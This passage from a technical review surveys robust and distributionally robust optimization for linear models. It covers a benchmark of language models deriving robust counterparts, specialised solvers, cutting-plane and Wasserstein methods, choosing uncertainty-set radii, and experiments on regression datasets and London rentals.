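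Bertsimas and Margaritis tried their ChatGPT prompts on seven case studies. Chen and colleagues built a larger test, in which a language model is asked to rewrite a robust linear program with box, budget or polyhedral uncertainty as an equivalent ordinary linear program. A second, stronger model turns the answer into code, and a solver computes the optimal value. The answer counts as correct if this value is within 0.0001 of the true optimal value, which comes from RSOME, a Python package that solves robust problems directly.

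Their method gives the model a set of written notes and leaves its parameters unchanged. When the model fails a training problem, another model reads the attempt and proposes changes to the notes. The system keeps a change only if the model can then solve that problem and still solve up to four others it solved before. After each round of eight training problems, the system tests the notes on 64 further problems and returns to the best earlier version if accuracy has fallen. The notes numbered only eight after ten rounds.

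The table shows the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model. The ordinary test has 64 problems with two to five variables. The hard test has 32 problems based on failures of the unaided model, and the large test has 32 problems with six or seven variables.

| Help given to the model | Ordinary | Hard | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 70.8 | 76.0 |
| Maximum reasoning effort | 90.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
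| Expert prompt of Bertsimas and Margaritis | 92.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| Learned notes | 97.4 | 94.8 | 85.4 |

The same notes raised accuracy on the ordinary test from 90.6% to 96.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 81.2% to 88.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The method solved 81.3% of 32 problems stated in everyday language, where the model must also formulate the robust problem.

The model made more errors on large problems whatever help it had, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the length of the text it has to process. Without help, it also made more errors when several constraints share the same uncertain numbers, solving only 76.0% of these problems. The notes raised this to 89.6%. Human derivations can also go wrong when constraints share uncertain numbers, as in the published inventory models that overstate their worst case.

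The scores may overstate how often the whole derivation is right, because the test would miss a wrong constraint that leaves the optimal value unchanged. The same constraint could matter when the data change. The test also covers only linear programs, not model training. For any set that SuppFunc accepts, software performs this step exactly, so there is little reason to risk an error rate of 3–15%. A language model could still help by translating a verbal description of the errors into constraints, which the analyst can then check.

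### A faster solver for classification

General conic solvers are accurate but become slow when a problem has many variables. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* develops solvers for the closed-form worst-case losses, treating classification and regression separately.

With the logistic loss f and a ball of radius ρ around each data point, the robust problem is to minimise the average of f(m_i − ρ‖θ‖_*), where m_i is the margin. Gradient descent is slow because the dual norm ‖θ‖_* is not differentiable everywhere. When the adversary can shift every feature, this norm is ‖θ‖₁, which is not differentiable where any coefficient is zero, as in sparse solutions.

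The paper moves the norm out of the objective by adding one variable t:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i f(m_i − at), subject to at ≥ ρ‖θ‖_*.

Here a is a fixed positive number that sets the scale of t. Increasing t never lowers the loss, so some optimal solution satisfies ρ‖θ‖_* = at, and the two problems have the same minimum. The objective is now smooth in θ and t, and the nonsmooth norm appears only in the constraint.

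Projected gradient descent can solve this version. Each step moves θ and t against the gradient and then replaces them with the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint. For the norm ‖θ‖₁, suppose the gradient step arrives at θ̃ and t̃ and violates the constraint. The nearest allowed pair, provided that its t is positive, is

θ_j = sgn(θ̃_j) max(0, |θ̃_j| − ρμ) and t = t̃ + aμ,

where μ is the number that makes at equal to ρ‖θ‖₁. Every coefficient shrinks by the same amount, and those that would change sign become zero. For example, take a = 1, ρ = 0.5, θ̃ = (3, 0.2) and t̃ = 0.5. Then μ = 0.8, which gives θ = (2.6, 0) and t = 1.3. Finding μ requires sorting the coefficients, so the projection takes time proportional to d log d, usually much less than computing the gradient over all the data. For the Euclidean norm there is an explicit formula, and the time is proportional to d.

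The next table gives the guaranteed rates at which the objective approaches its minimum. The last column shows how many times more steps are needed under each guarantee to make the gap 100 times smaller.

| Method | Data points used per step | Gap after k steps, up to a constant | Extra steps, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the original objective | all | 1/√k | 10,000 |
| Projected gradient descent | all | 1/k | 100 |
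| Accelerated projected gradient descent | all | 1/k² | 10 |
| Projected stochastic gradient descent | one | 1/√k | 10,000 |
| SAGA | one | 1/k | 100 |

The accelerated method uses momentum from the previous step. SAGA stores past gradients for individual data points and uses them to reduce the noise from using one point at a time. The paper recommends SAGA for datasets with many points and the accelerated method otherwise.

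When the model is linear, adversarial training for neural networks reduces to gradient descent on the original objective. If the uncertainty set is a box, a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs then finds the exact worst input. A better search for that input therefore brings no benefit, and any gain in speed has to come from the update of θ.

### Robust regression by repeated ridge regression

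For squared loss with boxes as uncertainty sets, the worst-case loss of point i is (|r_i| + ρ‖θ‖₁)². The regression solver uses an identity for the square of a sum. For non-negative numbers a_0, …, a_d,

(a_0 + … + a_d)² = min { a_0²/η_0 + … + a_d²/η_d },

where the minimum is over positive numbers η_0, …, η_d that add up to 1 (or an infimum, if some of the a's are zero). The best η's are proportional to the a's. For 3 and 1, equal η's give 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20, while η's of 3/4 and 1/4 give 12 + 4 = 16, which is (3 + 1)².

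Applying the identity to |r_i|, ρ|θ_1|, …, ρ|θ_d| removes the absolute values, since only their squares remain. With the η's held fixed, the robust problem becomes a ridge regression with weights:

minimise Σ_i w_i r_i² + Σ_j γ_jθ_j².

This problem has an explicit solution. The method then recomputes the weights from the new θ,

w_i = 1 + ρ‖θ‖₁/|r_i| and γ_j = (ρ/|θ_j|) Σ_i (|r_i| + ρ‖θ‖₁),

and repeats the two steps until θ settles. The problem is jointly convex in θ and the η's, so alternating between them leads to the global minimum, given a small safeguard against division by zero.

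The method reaches exact fits and zero coefficients through its weights. A point with a small residual gets a large weight, which holds its residual near zero, and a small coefficient gets a large penalty, which pushes it further towards zero. Exact fits and zero coefficients are common in robust regression, so the weights' denominators often approach zero. The paper adds a tiny constant, 10⁻²⁰ in its experiments, to keep the weights finite.

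Solving the ridge problem takes time proportional to d²n + d³, or n²d + n³ with an equivalent formula. With 504 data points and, say, 50,000 features, the second count is about 10,000 times smaller. If both n and d are large, the paper solves each ridge problem approximately with the conjugate gradient method, since an exact solution is unnecessary when the weights are about to change.

One experiment in the paper was to predict a trait of wheat plants from the whole-genome sequences of 504 lines. This is a demanding test because genetic data have far more features than data points. The tailored solver made robust regression practical on this problem, converging in less than five minutes, while the general-purpose tool CVXPY had not converged after a day. The robust model, with a default radius, had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.35, with an interquartile range of 0.27–0.46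 over resampled data. The Lasso, with its penalty weight chosen by cross-validation, had an R² of 0.38 and an interquartile range of 0.27–0.41. These ranges overlap too much to show which method is more accurate.

These solvers need a closed form and have been developed for particular losses and norms. For example, squared loss with the London squares cut by disks would still need a conic solver or another way to handle the adversary.

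### Keeping the adversary

Dualisation removes the adversary before the solver starts. A cutting-plane method keeps the adversary and works with a short list of data values that grows as needed. It repeats two steps:

1. Find the θ with the smallest worst-case loss over the values on the list.
2. Find the worst values in the full uncertainty sets for this θ, and add them to the list.

The first step gives a lower bound on the best robust loss, because it includes only some of the adversary's options. The second step computes the true worst-case loss of the current θ, which is an upper bound. The method stops when the lower bound is close enough to the lowest upper bound so far.

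The regression problem with one feature between 1 and 3, a target of −2 and the absolute error as the loss takes three rounds.

| Round | Feature values on the list | Best θ | Lower bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1, at x = 1 or x = 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | −4/3 | 2/3 | 2, at x = 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, θ = −1 fits the recorded value of 2 perfectly and is also the robust solution, but this is not proved until the lower bound reaches 1. The second θ is worse than the first, which is why the method has to store the best upper bound found so far. If the uncertainty sets are polytopes and the adversary always returns a vertex, the method stops after finitely many rounds.

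A cutting-plane method needs only a way to find the worst point for a given θ, which helps when a set is easy to search but hard to describe. For example, if the set consists of 0–1 vectors that satisfy some linear constraints, dualisation needs a description of the convex hull, while a cutting-plane method solves one integer program for each end of the residual interval in each round. The analyst can also see from the worst points which data values the model is protected against.

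### Cuts made of distributions

With an ambiguity set, the adversary chooses a whole distribution. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Tian and Zeng, 2026) adapts the cutting-plane idea to this case. It uses the classical result that if T limits on expected values define the ambiguity set and a worst distribution exists, then some worst distribution puts probability on at most T + 1 points. The adversary therefore only has to choose a short list of points and their weights.

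Their method adds the points to a common pool and lets the adversary choose new weights over the whole pool whenever θ changes. A small example shows why it discards the old weights. Suppose an uncertain number can be 0, 1 or 2, its mean is at most 1.5, and the adversary maximises its expected square. One earlier answer put probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, for an expected square of 0.5. Another put 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 2, for an expected square of 2. Reweighting the pooled points puts 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 2, which gives the true worst case, an expected square of 3.

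Finding a new worst distribution is the difficult step, because searching for its points and weights together involves products of unknowns. Tian and Zeng separate the two searches. They first solve a linear program to find the best weights for the current points. Its multipliers measure how much the optimal value would change if each limit in the ambiguity set were slightly relaxed. They then solve a second problem to find one new point whose loss exceeds its multiplier-weighted contribution to these limits. For one group of small problems with limits on second moments, the average time fell from 291 seconds with the joint search to 0.18 seconds with the separate one.

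They compared their method with dualisation on 160 knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within uncertain capacity limits. With a limit of one hour per run, dualisation solved 48.1% of the problems, cuts with the joint search solved 64.4%, and cuts with the separate search solved all of them within about 1,500 seconds. Dualisation solved fewer partly because one of the four ambiguity sets in the test had no usable dual reformulation.

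The type of decision variable made a large difference. The table covers the problems with limits on a first moment, where both approaches apply. It shows the range of average times, in seconds, across four groups of problems. The times for the separate search are for its faster version.

| Decision variables | Dualisation | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Some continuous | 4.5–16.8 | 8.2–24.1 |
| All integer | over 3,600 | 71–431 |

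Dualisation was faster in three of the four groups with continuous variables. With integer variables, the solver got poor bounds from the large dual problem and had to explore too many combinations. Results for a Wasserstein ball with the ℓ1 norm followed the same pattern.

Ordinary robust regression has only continuous coefficients, so these results suggest dualising it whenever the dual is of moderate size. Cuts become more attractive if the analyst also limits how many features the model uses, because that requires a yes-or-no variable for each feature. However, the results come from knapsack problems, and the relative speeds could differ for regression.

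### Dividing a transport budget

Even with continuous variables, the dual can be too large. With a Wasserstein ball, for example, requiring the features to stay in a known range adds multipliers to the dual. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) avoids these multipliers by solving the adversary's problem directly. The method requires the loss to be a maximum of finitely many pieces, each convex in θ and concave in the data, which includes the hinge and absolute losses but excludes the squared and logistic losses.

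For a fixed θ, the adversary only has to divide the transport budget among the data points. Suppose θ = 1, a single feature must lie between 0 and 4, and there are three positive examples, at 1, 2 and 3, all with zero hinge loss. Moving any of them to 0, a distance of 1, 2 or 3, raises its loss to 1. If the average distance can be at most 2/3, the total budget is 2. The adversary uses 1 unit to move the first example to 0 and the other to move half the probability of the second there. The total loss is 1.5, so the average is 0.5.

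Only one example had to be split. In general, n data points always have a worst distribution with at most n + 1 points, and the paper gives a fast way to find it. The full method alternates between this search and a gradient step that lowers the loss under the distribution just found. It returns the average of the θ's and the average of the distributions.

The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ζ², where ζ is the allowed error, so cutting the error to a tenth can take 100 times as many rounds. Conic solvers reach high accuracy more easily if the problem is small enough for them. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee report that their method is significantly faster than solving the reformulated problem with leading solvers. Their method suits large datasets when a moderately accurate θ is enough.

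Each round adds points to the averaged distribution, so it can end up with very many. The paper shows how to compress it to at most n + d + 1 points, which is 1,031 for 1,000 data points and 30 coefficients.

Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee warn that training an ordinary model on this distribution alone can fail, because the robust θ may be just one of many that minimise the expected loss under it. In the regression with one feature between 1 and 3, the worst distribution puts probability 3/4 on x = 1 and 1/4 on x = 3, and the expected loss is then exactly 1 for every θ from −2 to −2/3. An ordinary solver could return θ = −2, whose worst-case loss is 4, even though θ = −1 has a worst-case loss of 1.

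## How should the uncertainty set be chosen, and does robust training predict better?

The methods so far take the uncertainty set as given, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. The set can describe real errors or attacks, in which case its size should match theirs. It can also act as a regulariser that keeps the model from fitting noise in the targets, and then the best size may have little to do with errors in the features.

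### Known limits and probability bounds

The simplest way to choose an uncertainty set is to use a known limit on the error. Rounding to whole units causes an error of at most 0.5, and a flat whose location is masked to a 1 km square lies somewhere in that square. Such a set needs no assumption about probabilities, but it can include errors much larger than those that usually occur. This method does not work for errors that have no limit, such as normally distributed ones.

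If the analyst knows something about the distribution of the errors, a probability bound can replace the limit. In their paper on the Lasso, Xu and colleagues start from a chance constraint, which has to hold only with a stated probability:

minimise t, subject to Pr(‖(A + Δ)θ − y‖₂ ≤ t) ≥ 1 − η.

Here A is the recorded data matrix, Δ is the matrix of errors and η is the accepted risk. If the uncertainty set contains Δ with probability at least 1 − η, the worst-case loss over the set is a value of t that satisfies the constraint. This value may be higher than necessary, because many errors outside the set would not raise the loss above it.

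For column-wise sets, the analyst needs a limit c_j that the error in column j rarely exceeds. If the distribution is known, the analyst can estimate the probability of exceeding c_j by simulation and adjust c_j by bisection. If only the mean and covariance are known, Xu and colleagues bound this probability for every distribution with that mean and covariance, using a semidefinite program that generalises Markov's inequality. The bound still holds if the analyst overestimates the covariance.

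Suppose a feature has 100 readings, all rounded to whole units. The table shows the limit on the length of the feature's error vector under three assumptions.

| What the analyst assumes | Limit c_j |
|---|---|
| Each error is at most 0.5 | 5 |
| Errors are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 (95% probability) | 3.1 |
| Errors have mean 0 and variance 1/12, nothing else known (95% probability) | 12.9 |

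An uncertainty set built from the full distribution is smaller than one built from the hard limit. A set built from the mean and variance alone is larger than either, because they allow rare but enormous errors.

With several features, the probabilities also have to be combined. If the errors in each of ten columns stay within their limit with probability 95%, and the columns' errors are independent, all ten limits hold with probability only about 60%. Setting each column's probability to 99.5% guarantees at least 95% overall, even if the errors are dependent.

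### Cross-validation and Wasserstein guarantees

Cross-validation chooses the radius without a model of the errors. The analyst splits the data into parts and, for each candidate radius, leaves out each part in turn, trains on the rest and measures the loss on the part left out. The analyst then picks the radius with the lowest average loss. Selvi and colleagues set their Wasserstein radii this way, with five parts and eleven candidate values from 0 to 10. They also tried treating a label flip as equivalent to moving the features by a total of 1, √d or d. Even for a single Wasserstein ball, this grid takes 165 training runs.

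The method assumes that the held-out data resemble future data. If the held-out points are clean, it selects the radius whose trained model predicts clean data best, and that model may give little protection against attacks. An analyst who knows the attack can fix this by applying it to the held-out points. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* found in its experiments that training with the attack's radius is not always best.

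Statistical theory offers a radius for Wasserstein balls without cross-validation. In a result that Selvi and colleagues assemble from earlier work, the type-1 ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − η if its radius is at least a constant times

(log(1/η)/n)^(1/d).

The worst-case expected loss is then at least the true expected loss, with the same probability. The result assumes independent data from a light-tailed distribution, and every distribution on a bounded set is light-tailed. The exponent 1/d gives the slow rate noted earlier for Wasserstein balls. Selvi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb proportional to 1/√n and made sure their grid covered it.

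The constant is also a difficulty because a certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution, as Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They compare Wasserstein balls with conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from held-out data. Suppose the analyst has 100 held-out errors and wants a threshold that a new error stays below with probability 90%. Conformal prediction uses an error ranked slightly above the 90th smallest, such as the 91st, while the Wasserstein method adds a radius to the 90th. Conformal prediction assumes only that the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The Wasserstein method needs stronger assumptions, but it guarantees the threshold for every distribution in the ball. It can also give a tighter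 threshold when the largest held-out errors are few and far apart, because moving up one rank may then raise the conformal threshold a lot.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

For one common case, theory gives a radius that the analyst can compute from the features alone. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* considers squared loss with a box of half-width ρ around each data point. It assumes that the targets follow y = Aθ* + e, where θ* holds the true coefficients and e is noise. If

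ρ > 3‖Aᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁,

then the fitted coefficients θ̂ satisfy

(1/n)‖A(θ̂ − θ*)‖₂² ≤ 8ρ‖θ*‖₁((1/n)‖e‖₁ + 10ρ‖θ*‖₁).

The left-hand side is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the noise-free targets at the training points. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator in the condition on ρ, so the required radius stays the same. The Lasso has a similar guarantee, but its penalty weight must exceed 3‖Aᵀe‖_∞/n, which doubles when the noise doubles. The analyst must therefore know the noise level to set that weight from theory.

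The difference comes from the middle term in the earlier expansion of the robust loss, which is 2ρ‖θ‖₁ times the average absolute residual. Noisier targets leave larger residuals, so the penalty on the coefficients grows with the noise while ρ stays fixed. The square-root Lasso adapts to the noise in a similar way.

With normal noise of standard deviation σ and features of absolute value at most M, a radius proportional to M√((log d)/n), which does not depend on σ, meets the condition with high probability. For large n, the error bound is then proportional to Mσ√((log d)/n), so it still grows with the noise. This is the same rate as for a Lasso tuned with knowledge of σ. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* cites a later result by Xie and Huo (2024) that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to s(log d)/n, when only s of the true coefficients are nonzero and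 the features satisfy a condition that limits how strongly they are correlated.

The same paper turns the theory into a default radius:

1. Draw n independent standard normal numbers and call the vector e.
2. Compute ‖Aᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the results.

The ratio in step 2 is the earlier threshold for the zero solution, with e in place of the targets. If the targets were pure normal noise, training with the default radius would therefore return the zero solution 95% of the time. The default leaves out the factor of 3 because, according to the paper, the smaller radius works better in practice. The error bound therefore does not strictly cover the default.

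For 100 data points and ten uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the default radius is about 0.35. With the other settings unchanged, it is about 0.5 for 1,000 features and about 0.035 for 10,000 data points. The default radius is a regulariser rather than a measure of sensor error, because a sensor's errors do not shrink when the analyst collects more data. An analyst who knows the size of the real errors may need a very different value.

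### The default radius against a tuned Lasso

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* compares adversarial training at its default radius with a Lasso whose penalty weight comes from cross-validation. The table shows the R² of both methods on seven regression datasets. In the last two columns, an attacker can change every feature of a test point by up to 0.2. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average target.

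| Dataset | Data points | Robust, clean | Lasso, clean | Robust, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 60 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Wine | 4,898 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| House sales | 21,613 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
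| Diamonds | 54,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

On clean data, robust training tied with the tuned Lasso on three datasets and lost by 0.01 to 0.05 on the other four. With Euclidean balls in place of boxes, it tied with cross-validated ridge regression or lost by at most 0.02. The default radius is convenient because it needs no tuning. By contrast, a Lasso with the default weight in the scikit-learn software package explained none of the variance on any of the seven datasets. Skipping cross-validation is most useful for small datasets, where its results can be unreliable, and for very wide ones such as the wheat genomes, where each fit takes minutes.

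Under attack, robust training performed best on every dataset. The comparison puts the Lasso at a disadvantage, because cross-validation had chosen its penalty weight for clean data. On the diabetes data, the two methods can produce almost the same coefficients, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.04 probably reflects how strongly each one shrank them. A Lasso with a larger weight might have closed much of that gap.

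On the larger datasets, the type of model mattered far more than the type of penalty. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, explained 97% of the variance in diamond prices and 87% in house prices, compared with 89% and 68% for the linear models. On the two smallest datasets, gradient boosting did worse than robust linear regression, explaining 63% of the variance for pollution and 30% for diabetes.

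The theory behind the default radius mostly does not apply to classification. In the paper's experiments, robust training with this radius was mostly comparable to logistic regression with a default ridge penalty, and clearly better only on the wheat data.

### London rentals with hidden locations

In their London experiment, Luxenberg and colleagues test an uncertainty set that describes real uncertainty about the features. They started from a public dataset of Airbnb rentals and removed those that cost more than 1,000 euros a night or lay more than 7 km from the city centre, leaving 3,400. They then dropped the categorical features, which left nine features, including longitude, latitude, distance from the centre and an index of restaurant quality nearby. They drew 1,000 rentals for training and 500 for testing.

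Ordinary least squares with all nine features had a root-mean-square test error of 138 euros. This was the baseline. They then hid the exact locations in the 1 km squares and compared three ways to cope:

- drop the two coordinates and use the other seven features;
- use robust regression with the whole square as the uncertainty set;
- use robust regression with the square cut by the disk around the city centre.

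They measured the mean squared test error in excess of the baseline. Dropping the coordinates gave the largest excess error, and the squares gave less. The squares cut by disks, which are smaller sets, gave the least and came close to the baseline with full data.

Yet Luxenberg and colleagues say they do not advocate robust regression for this problem. Replacing each hidden location with the centre of its uncertainty set is much simpler and does nearly as well as their best robust method, probably because the uncertainty is small. If a rental is equally likely to be anywhere in its square, using the square's centre gives each coordinate an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 km. Rentals spread evenly over a disk of radius 7 km would have a standard deviation of 3.5 km in each coordinate. The error would then account for less than 1% of the variance in location, which leaves little for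 any method to correct. The experiment demonstrates the software well but is a weak test of whether robust training predicts better.

The sets could also have been smaller. A rental at a known distance from the centre lies on a circle, but a circle is not convex, so Luxenberg and colleagues enlarge it to the disk. If the square again has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the city centre is at (0, 0) and the distance is 1.2 km, the circle crosses the square in a short arc from (1, 0.66) to (0.66, 1). On this arc, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.66 and 1.70, while in the part of the square inside the disk it ranges from 0 to 1.70.

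Taking the convex hull of a set leaves the worst case unchanged, so the analyst can replace the arc with its hull, the thin sliver between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. In the software this takes one more linear constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.66. The rental is exactly 1.2 km from the centre, but the disk alone only requires it to be at most that far away.

### When the errors are random

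A common objection is that worst-case training is too cautious when errors are random. It treats every error as raising the loss, although random errors lower it about as often as they raise it. In the earlier example with θ = (3, 4), a residual of 2 and a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2, the worst-case squared loss was 9. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the expected loss is 4.25, only slightly above the loss of 4 at the recorded point.

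Shrinkage can be the wrong correction for random errors. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the feature has variance 1, and the recorded feature contains an independent error with variance 0.25. With plenty of data, ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 1/1.25 = 0.8. This is the best coefficient for linear prediction if future features contain the same kind of error, but if they are exact, the best coefficient is 1. With normally distributed data, robust training returns less than 0.8, which is worse in both cases. The argument for robust training is stronger when the sample is small, or when future errors are deliberate or larger than those in the training data.

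One reply to the objection is to share the adversary's budget across the data points. In their paper on support vector machines, Xu and colleagues look for a budget that the total error stays within with probability 1 − η. Such a budget is easy to estimate by simulation. Take 100 data points with one feature, whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The absolute errors add up to less than about 9 with probability 95%. If each point has its own interval instead, each interval needs a half-width of about 0.35 to contain all 100 errors with the same probability. The adversary can then move the data by a total of 35, almost four times as much. The shared budget can be smaller because large errors in some points usually come with small errors in others.

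Xu and colleagues also suggest two ways to choose this budget without cross-validation:

- If the budget itself is uncertain, the analyst can use its expected value. The penalty is proportional to the budget, so averaging the robust loss over a budget that is equally likely to be 5 or 15 gives the robust loss for a budget of 10.
- The analyst can split the sample into two equal halves and treat one as a disturbed copy of the other. The size and direction of the differences then suggest a budget and a norm.

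Another response is to make the sets smaller, as the disks did in London, and data can help with this. Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025), in *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, trace excessive caution to the shape of the set and the worst-case objective. They use a union of small polytopes fitted to past errors, because a union can follow an irregular pattern more closely than one box or ellipsoid. Their objective combines the worst case over a set with the worst expected value over a group of distributions.

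Their case studies do not involve regression, where part of the benefit would disappear. For a linear predictor with a convex loss, gaps in the set do not affect the worst case, so a union helps only if its convex hull is smaller than the set it replaces. For example, if past errors cluster near (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is a narrow strip, while the smallest box around them is roughly the unit square.

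Fitting uncertainty sets also requires enough data. Li and colleagues give the example of controlling a building's climate over 12 hours in half-hour steps, where the uncertain quantity is the error in the temperature forecast. A year of records contains 17,520 single errors but only 730 separate 12-hour sequences. Fitting the set to single errors therefore makes better use of the data, but with three polytopes per step, there are 3^24, or about 282 billion, possible sequences of polytopes. Li and colleagues avoid listing these sequences by finding the worst case with one mixed-integer program.

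### Robust overfitting

Errors on new attacked data are often much larger than the robust training error, as *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* notes. Selvi and colleagues call this robust overfitting and cite evidence from deep networks that it is more severe than ordinary overfitting.

The earlier example with data points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shows how it happens. With Euclidean balls of radius 0.1, robust training returns the exact fit θ = (3, 4, 0), and an attacker limited to that radius can cause a squared loss of at most 0.25 at each training point. But if a new point (0, 0, 1) has a target of 5, the model predicts 0, and the squared loss is 25 even without an attack. The new point is 1.41 away from both training points, far outside the balls, so the robust training loss does not bound the loss there. With many features, most new points are far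 from all the training points.

Selvi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Bennouna and others that splits the extra error into a part from the attack and a part from having a finite sample. This supports combining pointwise balls, which guard against the attack, with a Wasserstein ball, which guards against sampling error. Larger pointwise balls are a poor substitute for the Wasserstein ball.

The errors under attack, given earlier as averages over ten datasets, differed widely between datasets. Selvi and colleagues trained each method on only 15% of the records and tested it on another 40%, repeating this ten times per dataset. Pointwise robustness alone had a slightly higher error than ordinary logistic regression on three of the ten datasets, even against the attacks it was built for. Adding the Wasserstein ball lowered the error on all ten, by between 0.4 and 9.8 percentage points. The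 largest gain was on an audiology dataset, where the error fell from 21.5% to 11.8%.

These results show that pointwise robustness is not enough by itself when data are scarce, but not that the addition has to be a Wasserstein ball. If labels cannot flip, the ball adds exactly a norm penalty to the loss, and the two methods without the ball had no such penalty. The comparison did not include logistic regression with an ordinary, cross-validated norm penalty, which might have achieved much of the same gain.
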